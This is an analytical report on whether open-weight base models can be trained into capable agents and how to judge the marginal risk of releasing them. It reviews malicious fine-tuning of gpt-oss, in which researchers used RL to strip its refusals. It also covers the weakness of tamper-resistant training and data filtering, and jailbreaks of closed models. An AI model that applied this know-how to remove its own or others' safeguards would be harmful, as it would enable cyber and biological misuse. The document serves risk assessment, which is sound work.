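The measured improvement depends heavily on which starting score is used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points using Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's scaffold, but by only 0.7 points using Moonshot AI's result. Some of the apparent improvement probably came from familiarity with Cursor's tools. The gain on Terminal-Bench depends less on the starting score, at 11 to 14 points for Composer 2 and 18 to 22 for Composer 2.5.

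The largest gain was on CursorBench, which Cursor makes from its engineers' real programming sessions. Its requests are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the public SWE-bench tests. The tasks resemble those used in training, so the score partly reflects how closely the training matched the test. Someone building an agent for a single purpose wants that close match. An attacker who only wants to break into software could likewise ignore performance on other tasks.

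Independent results suggest the improvement was real. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each at its highest setting in its own developer's tool.

This performance took a lot of compute. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's additional training and RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* estimates from Cursor's chart that the remainder was 7.5% for Kimi K2 and 7.5% for Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore used almost six times as much compute as had gone into the model it started from. For Composer 2 the ratio was about three to one, according to a statement by Cursor's Lee Robinson in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community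 Discovery*. Cursor hasn't disclosed how its share was divided between prediction training and RL, or given a total in GPU-hours.

An outsider can therefore use open weights to get close to the best closed agents in one field, but in this case the outsider was Cursor, a company that could soon afford to train its own model. It is now training a larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI. Open weights save such rich companies time and money, but those companies can do without them. Open weights matter more to people who can afford a modest amount of post-training but could never afford to train the original model.

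### Training that starts from a base model

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 were already agents before the extra training. Base models are closer to pure predictors, and most fail completely in an ordinary agent scaffold. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) gave six base models the SWE-bench Verified tasks with no examples to follow. Five fixed nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version fixes 80.6% of the faults. The sixth, a Qwen3.5 base model, fixed 20.2%.

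Qin and colleagues got much better results from base models by presenting the task as a log and supplying the first three steps. The zero scores therefore reflect difficulty with issuing commands in the right format more than difficulty with programming. Another experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this. They replayed a successful agent's work until just before the first edit that made the tests pass, then let base models continue. With 32 tries per task, the best base models passed the tests on up to 83.7% of tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified. The replayed steps already contained much of the diagnosis, but the base models could often finish the repair.

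A fairly small amount of SFT supplies the missing behaviour. Yu and colleagues trained three of the base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2's prediction stage. On SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-3-Nano went from 0% to 28.5%, Nemotron-3-Super from 0% to 53.1%, and the Qwen3.5 model from 20.2% to 61.2%. Each ended 7 to 10 points below its developer's own post-trained version. Some models have seen the benchmark's problems in training, so these scores are better for comparing models than for judging how many real faults they would fix.

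*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data for Nvidia's Nemotron base models contains almost no records of agents at work. A newer and smaller Nemotron model still reached 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified after 100 billion tokens of SFT, and a larger one reached 72.9%. So a predictor can become a competent software agent even if its original training data contained very few records of agents. Adding a stage of software-engineering data before the SFT, including a small share of agents' records, raised these scores by only 3.8 and 1.4 points.

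The larger Nemotron model did worse on long tasks, scoring only 11.7% on DeepSWE after the same SFT, or 15.7% with the extra stage. GLM-5.3 scores 66.9 on a version of that test. The models differ in size as well as training, so RL can't explain the whole gap. But these results suggest that an outside trainer can produce an agent for short repairs on a modest budget, and that producing one for long-horizon work takes much more.

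There is less evidence on RL from base models, because most trainers combine it with SFT. Moonshot AI built Kimi-Dev from a Qwen2.5 base model with SFT and RL, and *SWE-Master* (2026) lists it at 48.6% on SWE-bench Verified. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that the model reached that score as an agent after fine-tuning on records that anyone could download, with no RL on multi-step tasks. *SWE-Master* also lists daVinci-Dev, which was built from the same base model without RL, at 58.5%.

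The effect of RL is easier to isolate in runs that started from chat models. *Agent-RLVR* raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model from 9.4% to 22.4%, though SFT on the model's own successful attempts reached 20.8%. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), RL raised a smaller Qwen3 model from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified after a round of fine-tuning and then more than 100 rounds of RL.

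None of these experiments started with a predictor such as Scientist AI. Converting one into an agent might take more SFT, since it would first have to learn to write commands. The Nemotron results give little reason to expect that leaving agents' records out of its training data would protect it from conversion.

### Whether RL creates ability or brings it out

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already had. They usually test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

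pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the chance per attempt to 50%, the trained model looks far more capable, even though the base model could already produce the solution. If the base model's chance was exactly zero, more attempts would not have helped, and RL has added the ability to solve the problem.

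In 2025 Yue and colleagues concluded that RL with checkable rewards mainly sharpens what base models can already do. Wu and colleagues reported a stronger result the same year. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of that result, RL improves single attempts, but over many attempts the trained model loses more correct solutions than it gains. Training concentrates the model on approaches that worked, so it stops exploring others.

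Yu and colleagues' results fit this view. They ranked ten base models by how much probability each assigned to the decisive edit in a successful agent's work. This ranking almost matched how the post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified, with a correlation of 0.964, where 1 would mean the same order. The base model therefore gives some indication of how the later agent will perform. But ten models is a small sample, and developers who are good at prediction training may simply be good at post-training too.

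Cursor's results suggest the opposite. Composer 2's average score and its best result over several attempts both rose during training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was "learning new solution paths". The study of multi-step RL discussed earlier likewise found that trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Agents' tasks may differ from the single-answer problems used in much of the earlier work, because an agent can run a test and use what it learns in the next step.

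A rising best-of-k score is only weak evidence of new ability when k is small. If RL raised the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would rise from under 2% to 56%, even though the base model could have found the solution with enough tries. To settle the question, researchers would have to run base models thousands of times on each long task, and hardly anyone does this because every run is expensive.

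For long tasks the distinction also matters less in practice. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 61%. Training that only makes each step more reliable, without adding any new ability, can therefore turn an almost useless agent into a useful one. The untrained model could match a single attempt by the trained one if someone ran it about 200 times and had a way to recognise success. That may be practical for finding flaws in a private copy of some software, but it is much less practical against a live network, where the failed attempts could alert the defenders.

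The two views have different consequences for releasing a base model. If RL mostly brings out existing ability, the released model already has most of the later agent's abilities, and a developer could roughly estimate the danger before release by giving the model many attempts and good starting steps. Singhal and colleagues tried several such measures, including a version of Yu and colleagues' measure, and found that none tracked post-training results closely enough to guide their decisions.

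If RL creates much of the ability, the base model is less dangerous by itself, and turning it into a capable agent depends more on environments, skill and computing power. But then no test of the base model could show how far training might take it, and the limit would keep rising as environments and methods improved. The evidence so far suggests that prediction training supplies most of the knowledge and many of the individual skills, and that post-training makes them reliable over long tasks. On either view, a base model's poor score in an agent scaffold does not show that its weights are safe to publish.

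### Whether developers can block the conversion

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Developers can, for example, simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model so that the attack fails. Casper and colleagues found that these methods perform much worse in other people's tests than their inventors report. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when separate teams attacked the models, the best defences held for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

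Several hundred steps is a small obstacle to someone already planning a serious training run, and Yu and colleagues' SFT took 1,000. Researchers have also mostly tested the defences for a narrower purpose, which is to stop a model from relearning dangerous facts or dropping its refusals. To stop a model from becoming an agent, a defence would have to resist training on harmless tasks such as repairing software, and many legitimate users want to train open weights on those same tasks.

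A more durable method is to filter the data before prediction training, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents related to biological weapons. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. It greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject, and the effect survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on that scale may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, if the attacker can get the right data. An attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, had little effect.

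A model without dangerous knowledge can still look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when they put a relevant textbook or paper into its input, and an agent with a search tool can find such documents itself. This weakens filtering most when someone has turned the model into an agent. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, so a model without this knowledge may still be a worse researcher than one that has it, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

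Filtering also leaves intact the general skills an agent uses. To repair a program, a model has to understand instructions, write commands, interpret error messages and remember what it has already tried. It learns these skills from ordinary code, manuals and discussions, and removing all of that would leave a model hardly worth releasing. Removing only the records of agents wouldn't be enough, as the Nemotron models show. Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter because attack and defence use the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons, where a model may lack specific facts it needs, than against cyberattacks.

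A developer's own post-training might make it somewhat harder for others to turn released weights into agents. Singhal and colleagues cite evidence that very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from RL, and report seeing the same effect. A developer could publish only a heavily fine-tuned version and withhold the base model. Nobody seems to have tested this as a safeguard, and an outsider might undo the effect with further prediction training like Cursor's.

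The remaining way to prevent retraining is to hold back part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which users run some layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on a server. This slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers. A model split this way is also no longer open-weight. A developer who publishes all the weights should assume that someone with enough money and skill will be able to train them into an agent.

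## Judging a release by the agents that can be trained from it

If outsiders can train published weights into an agent, testing the published model shows only part of what the release makes possible. An assessor needs to measure both the weights' *capability as released*, which is what the model can do before anyone trains it further, and their *capability after tuning*, which is the most an outside trainer can get from them with further training and tools.

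"The most" needs limits, because a trainer with unlimited money could use the weights as a head start on a much larger project, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The definition therefore has to state the trainer's budget, data and skill. For weights W and resources r,

T(W, r) = the highest S(W, m) over all methods m that r allows

Here S is the score on a test of some dangerous skill, and m is a method, meaning a combination of training, scaffold and number of attempts. The resources might be $2 million of computing time, public hacking exercises to train on, and a team that has run RL before. Leaving the model unchanged also counts as a method, so T can't be lower than the released model's score. Nobody can try every method, so a tuning experiment shows only that T is at least as high as the best score it reached.

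### One predictor, one rival and three margins

Suppose a developer wants to publish a new predictor-like model, and the test scores skill at cyberattacks from 0 to 100. The new model scores 10 as released and 55 after tuning. The best existing open model, which is already an agent, scores 40 as released and 50 after tuning with the same resources. These numbers are invented.

| Comparison | Calculation | Margin | What the margin shows |
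|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model tuned | 10 − 40 | −30 | What the release adds for people who use models as published |
| Only the new model tuned | 55 − 40 | +15 | How far an agent trained from the new weights could surpass the open models people can download today |
| Both models tuned | 55 − 50 | +5 | What the release adds for someone able and willing to train a model |

When neither model is tuned, the predictor trails by 30 points. People can keep using the stronger model, so the margin counts as zero rather than −30, and the release adds nothing to what they could already do with off-the-shelf models. This comparison is right for an attacker who can't train a model, but only until someone else trains the predictor and shares the result.

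The 15-point lead overstates what the release adds. The trainer could have spent the same money on the existing model and reached 50, so 10 of the 15 points were available without the release. Comparing against the untuned existing model can't understate what a release adds, because T is never lower than that model's score as released. This makes the comparison useful for screening. If the tuned predictor had failed to beat the untuned existing model, tuning the existing model too could not have changed the result.

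For skilled attackers, the relevant margin is the gap between the two models after both are tuned with the same resources. The release would raise the score of the best agent they could train from 50 to 55.

In this example, a model that could hardly act gains 45 points from training and becomes the strongest open agent, but its release adds only 5 points over what trainers could already get by tuning the existing model. If the existing model had reached 60 after tuning, the release would have added nothing on this test. Added agency therefore counts against release only to the extent that trainers couldn't get similar agency from weights they already have.

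The margin also depends on the trainer's resources. With $20,000 instead of $2 million, the predictor might reach only 25 while the existing agent reaches 45. The release would then help only well-funded trainers and the people they share their agents with. Test scores also don't measure harm. A five-point difference could be noise, or it could determine whether an agent succeeds against a well-defended target.

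### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer acts as the attacker and trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

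The imagined attacker has technical expertise, a strong RL system, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but couldn't have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. These assumptions about the attacker's resources are generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $6.3 million at an assumed $3 per hour. Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods, which few attackers could match.

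The researchers first removed the model's refusals with a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with little effect on general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the team ran RL on gpt-oss with a web browser, so that the model learned to search while reasoning. The training data combined public and internal biology questions with browsing tasks that OpenAI had used for an earlier product. In early experiments, the model trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

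For cybersecurity, they gave the model a command line with hacking tools installed and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string. The model could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test. Cyber ranges are imitation networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

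The main closed comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. The open comparisons were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which received any MFT. Perplexity's Deep Research product, which apparently combined R1 with a browser, gave a rough idea of what search would add.

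### Results in biology and cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores substantially. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned model scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, despite the extra training data.

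Tuned gpt-oss also scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one. On that test, which covers practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, it led by one point. That lead came from a near-final version of the model, and in the results OpenAI reports in the model card, o3 leads on this test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests and found that tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

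The tuned model was generally the strongest open model in biology, but its lead was small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on the unwritten-knowledge test and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on one test of protocol errors. On the long threat questions, its difference from all three open rivals was within noise. It led clearly only on a new set of laboratory problems that experts wrote from their own work, and the model already led on those before MFT.

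The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed about 3 points below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, but the model card reports no success even with them.

Some of the methods that had worked in biology helped little or not at all in the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so removing refusals could not help. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing gave useful information in only 4%. Supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that picked the best of several proposed commands added no more than four points.

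The model looked more capable when allowed repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. Well-funded attackers might be able to make that many attempts offline, but probably not on a live system.

OpenAI published the weights after its internal safety group concluded that even the tuned model did not reach the High capability level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of release to be small, though they acknowledged that gpt-oss might have slightly more biological capability than existing open models.

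### Why the small gains don't carry over to a predictor

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst the rival open models could do, because they left those models untuned. In the invented example, this corresponds to measuring the 15-point margin rather than the 5-point one. Leaving the rivals untuned was cautious for OpenAI's own decision, since tuning them could only have made gpt-oss stand out less. But it means the study can't show how capable open models as a group already were after training by a skilled attacker.

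The cybersecurity tests compared tuned gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models. They show that it was weak by OpenAI's standards, but they don't measure how much the release added to the hacking ability that people could already get from open weights.

The more serious limit on applying these results to a predictor-like model is that gpt-oss was already an agent. Before release, OpenAI had given it extensive reinforcement learning and taught it to use a browser, run Python code and call other software. Wallace and colleagues therefore didn't expect further training to change it dramatically, and they cite the earlier training to explain the small cyber gains. Most of the tuned model's failures were in general agent skills: it wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained those skills at length,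 so a few hundred hacking exercises did little to improve them.

A predictor would start without most of those skills, and the first round of training could add far more. For instance, after a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning, Nvidia's Nemotron base models went from repairing no software faults to repairing up to half of them. Of the two models in the invented example, gpt-oss resembles the existing model, which gains 10 points from tuning, rather than the predictor, which gains 45.

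OpenAI also chose not to fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third field that its safety policy tracks. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was far from High in that field, and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to raise the necessary agentic abilities much. That expectation is reasonable for a model with gpt-oss's history, but an assessor would have to test it for a predictor.

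An older model gained much more from a tiny budget. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made for programming and allowed an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100, worth about $24 at $3 per hour. The attacker could do five things:

- make more attempts at each task
- allow more steps per attempt
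- have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- have the model redesign its scaffold
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts

Within this budget, the attacker could raise the success rate on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40% relative to the starting score. The attacker used no stronger model or outside data, so the improvement came from the model's own abilities and feedback from the tasks.

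The comparison with gpt-oss is loose. Wei and colleagues used challenges from a high-school competition, and OpenAI no longer reports results on these because they are too easy to indicate much about risk. Four of the five options also don't change the weights, so the whole gain can't be attributed to fine-tuning. Still, their result shows that assessors can't assume the small cyber gains from malicious fine-tuning are typical of open models.

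Wei and colleagues also explain why the definition of capability after tuning has to include the number of attempts. A login page may lock an account after a few mistakes, so the same weights can have a high T for finding flaws in a private copy of a program and a much lower T for breaking into a live system.

### METR's review of the method

Three outside reviewers examined OpenAI's plan before the release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its post about the review, METR says it assessed only the method, not whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post.

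METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts, so a model's result there could decide whether OpenAI classed it as High. In response to the urgent recommendations, OpenAI:

- fixed faults in ProtocolQA that had inflated scores, and ran all the models again
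- added the training data with deliberate errors in protocols
- measured the effect of extra attempts
- spelled out the imagined attacker's money, skill and data
- reported results for a version that had lost only its refusals, which helps to separate unwillingness from inability

METR considered these five recommendations implemented. It considered the sixth, to publish clear criteria for classing a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the tuned model's published scores came to a result that would have counted against release.

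METR's table lists eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, though METR says OpenAI reported nine. OpenAI declined the reviewers' proposal to use a best-of-several scaffold in every test because it expected little further gain. The small effect in the cyber tests supports this for gpt-oss, but a developer testing a predictor would need to try scaffolds much more widely, since they can turn an apparently useless base model into a working agent.

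METR also points out that OpenAI didn't ask reviewers to consider a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further. Such a company would have no harmful intent and might have far more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined. This is one of the most likely ways for a predictor to become a widely available agent, because legitimate developers have good commercial reasons to train it.

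### A rule for other developers

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers may miss dangerous abilities or add superficial safeguards that only look good in an evaluation.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst-case abilities of its Inkling models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company mainly asked whether publication would add material risk beyond existing open models, and concluded that this was unlikely. The company calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether making the models easy to customise could make harmful abilities easier to use. This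 matters for a predictor because two models with the same capability after tuning may take very different amounts of work to get there.

In 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the developer Z.ai proposed making this practice a general rule. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers assess an open model by the capability a well-resourced outsider can extract through fine-tuning. It treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before publication. The proposal carries some weight because Z.ai itself publishes leading open models, including GLM-5.3.

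The framework distinguishes four kinds of people who might misuse a model. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, and skilled developers can do light fine-tuning on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's developer. Tse and colleagues stress that these groups can't be considered separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run.

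Under the framework, developers should also assess marginal risk by comparing an open model with existing tools and closed models. The added risk is considered minimal if the model offers only what is already cheap and accessible. A developer who follows both instructions should tune the comparison models as well. Otherwise, the developer would compare the new model's worst-case score with the other models' ordinary scores and overstate the marginal risk.

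Tse and colleagues add a simpler precaution, treating an open model as dangerous at a lower as-released score than a closed one. This works poorly for predictors. Suppose 50 is the danger level for a closed model, and a developer lowers it to 35 for open ones. In the invented example, the existing agent scores 40 as released and would be flagged as dangerous. The predictor scores 10 and would pass, although tuning raises it to 55 and the agent only to 50. A fixed safety margin assumes that tuning adds roughly the same amount to every model. That is least likely when one model is already an agent and the other isn't, so the developer has to carry out the tuning.

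### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the danger

Critics can object that most attackers won't spend millions of dollars on reinforcement learning. Figures in Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, support this objection. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, and puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning of an open model at $1 million to $10 million.

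Zhang describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and time, as well as their money. One of his examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has access to a university laboratory but less than $1,000 and only basic experience with AI. Another is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million who can build software around a model but don't alter its weights, and who want results within a week. Neither would attempt anything like OpenAI's MFT. A developer who publishes only a worst-case score may therefore make a model seem more dangerous than most people who might misuse it could make it.

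The objection is weaker for richer attackers. By Zhang's figures, the ransomware group Conti had a budget in the same $1 million to $10 million range, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. States can spend far more. These attackers are rare, but they could account for a large share of the expected harm.

It also assumes that the attacker pays for the training, but the graduate researcher and the five criminals could download an agent that someone else trained and shared. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous skills could be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work, so the trainer doesn't need to be malicious. A worst-case test should therefore use the budget of the best-funded trainer likely to share a model.

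Worst-case tests can also understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and that their cyber exercises included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had obtained better results by having a model delegate work to copies of itself. They also didn't try further prediction training to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Their score is therefore only the worst result that one team found in a limited time, and calling it "worst case" is misleading.

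Still, the critics are right that a high score after tuning isn't an estimate of risk. Marginal risk is a difference between expected harms, so an assessor has to multiply the harm a tuned agent would add by the chance that someone trains it and it reaches people who would misuse it. If the agent would add $100 million of damage a year and that chance is 5%, it adds $5 million a year to the expected harm. The test helps estimate the damage but provides almost no evidence about the chance.

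Developers could answer much of the objection by testing several budgets and reporting each result. Zhang recommends that they describe the attackers they have in mind before testing, so that readers can tell whose abilities a score represents. Results may differ little across budgets for a model like gpt-oss. They could differ widely for a predictor, since a small budget may be enough to produce an agent for short tasks, while long-horizon work seems to take much more. A single test at either end of that range would be a poor measure of what the release adds.

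## Choosing the baseline

The invented predictor scored 55 out of 100 at cyberattacks after tuning. To turn that score into a margin, an assessor has to choose a baseline, the set of tools or state of the world to compare it with. The earlier example used the best existing open model. Researchers, governments and companies also use several other baselines, and the same release can look harmless or alarming depending on which one is chosen.

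### Six baselines

The simplest baseline is web search and textbooks. It shows how much a model helps someone who mainly lacks information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) places models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines in its lowest tier of biological and chemical risk.

A closed model with working safeguards is a natural baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish weights or sell access through an API. If the models are otherwise equal, the difference in risk between them is the risk that openness adds.

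Attackers can sometimes get round a closed model's safeguards by tricking the model into answering (a jailbreak) or by splitting a harmful job into questions that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI represented both methods in its biology tests with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. A closed model with its safeguards bypassed is a good baseline for a determined attacker, but it makes an open release look too safe if most attackers either can't bypass the safeguards or soon lose their accounts.

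Existing open models are the best baseline for judging what one more set of weights adds, since nobody can withdraw the earlier ones.

Hired human labour is a baseline for both the work and the knowledge that an attacker could buy from a skilled person, and for what they would cost. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for their cybersecurity tests, but they expected a professional to solve every cyber range and most of the hacking challenges.

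The last baseline is the world at a fixed past date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Later models are never added to this baseline, so comparing a model with it shows how far AI as a whole has raised the risk.

### One release, six verdicts

Suppose a developer will publish the predictor only if its score after tuning is at most 5 points above the baseline. All the scores here are invented.

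| Baseline | Baseline score | Predictor's margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with web search and textbooks | 10 | +45 | Withhold |
| Closed model, safeguards working | 25 | +30 | Withhold |
| Closed model, safeguards bypassed | 80 | −25 | Publish |
| Best existing open model, tuned | 50 | +5 | Publish |
| Hired professional | 70 | −15 | Publish |
| Tools of 2021 | 20 | +35 | Withhold |

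The developer could justify either decision by picking a baseline. But marginal risk is the difference between the world with the release and the world without it. Without the release, all of today's tools would still exist, and each attacker would use the best one they could get, so the right baseline differs between attackers.

Suppose 10% of attackers can bypass a closed model's safeguards, 20% can tune an open model themselves, and 70% rely on ready-made tools. The best tool available to the last group is the existing open model, which scores 40 untuned. If someone shares the tuned predictor, the three groups gain 0, 5 and 15 points respectively. The weighted average is 11.5, so the developer should withhold the weights. If someone had already shared a tuned version of the existing model, the last group would gain only 5 points. The average would then fall to 4.5, and the developer could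 publish the weights.

The comparison with closed models depends heavily on how well their safeguards work. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its closed model Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A weaker open agent would add little to what attackers can do if they could reliably bypass Astra's safeguards, but it might be the strongest tool most attackers can get if those safeguards hold.

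The comparison with hired labour can also mislead, because the success rate per task ignores price. Suppose a professional charges $4,000 per target and breaks into 30% of them, while the agent costs $40 per target and breaks into 10%. With $40,000, an attacker can get into 3 of 10 targets by hiring the professional, or 100 of 1,000 by running the agent. The professional is better at each attack, but the agent does far more damage for the same money if there are enough targets and defenders don't notice the pattern. A professional may also refuse to commit a crime, or report the client.

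### Web search as a baseline for agents

Web search is a useful baseline because almost every attacker has it and researchers can cheaply give it to a control group. A hacker can use it to find not only articles but also free tools, such as Metasploit, that do part of the work. Web search is close to the right comparison for a predictor that nobody trains further, because both supply information that a person then has to act on.

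As a baseline for an agent, web search can lead researchers to overstate or understate the agent's effect, depending on what they measure. If they measure only access to information, they will probably understate it, because they leave out the skilled work the agent saves. In OpenAI's cyber tests of gpt-oss, for example, browsing seldom helped, although it might have helped more if the researchers hadn't blocked sites with solutions.

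If researchers measure completed attacks instead, they will probably overstate what the new release adds. A novice with a search engine completes very few attacks, so researchers who use that baseline count everything existing agents can already do as a gain from the new model. In the table, the predictor beats web search by 45 points, but the tuned existing model already beats web search by 40, so the new release adds only 5 points.

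Web search is therefore most useful alongside a baseline of existing agents. The gap between the two baselines shows how much agents in general have raised the risk. Researchers also need to specify which search engine they mean, because one that includes AI-generated answers is no longer a baseline without AI. Using web search as it was in 2021, before ChatGPT, avoids this problem.

### How small margins add up

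When the baseline is the best existing open model, it rises with every stronger release. Suppose the best open agent scores 40 after tuning, agents become seriously dangerous above 75, and developers agree that each new model may exceed the last by up to 5 points. If each release adds 4 points, the ninth will score 76, which is above the danger threshold even though every developer followed the rule.

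A single company could also get round the rule by splitting a 12-point increase, which would break the rule if released all at once, into three releases that add 4 points each.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI raised this problem in 2025, in the same paper that judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small. They warned that open models could reach the High or Critical level through many small advances, with no single release standing out, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if every release looks acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

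In principle, marginal risk accounts for all of the harm. If H₀ is the expected harm before the series and H₉ the expected harm after the ninth release, then

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (H₉ − H₈) = H₉ − H₀

The nine margins add up to the whole increase, but assessors underestimate the total when they treat small margins as zero. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so assessors could dismiss a 4-point gain as noise nine times in a row.

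Equal gains in points can also come with very unequal gains in harm. If agents do little damage until they can break into well-defended systems, the ninth release may add more harm than the other eight together, even though a rule based on points would treat all nine alike.

A developer could compare each release's added harm with its added benefit instead of setting a fixed allowance. This would catch a sudden jump in harm, if the developer predicted it. But a model that is only slightly more capable than the last open model may also be only slightly more useful, so its developer can't count everything that open models do for science and business as a benefit of this release.

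### A fixed date, a ceiling or a budget

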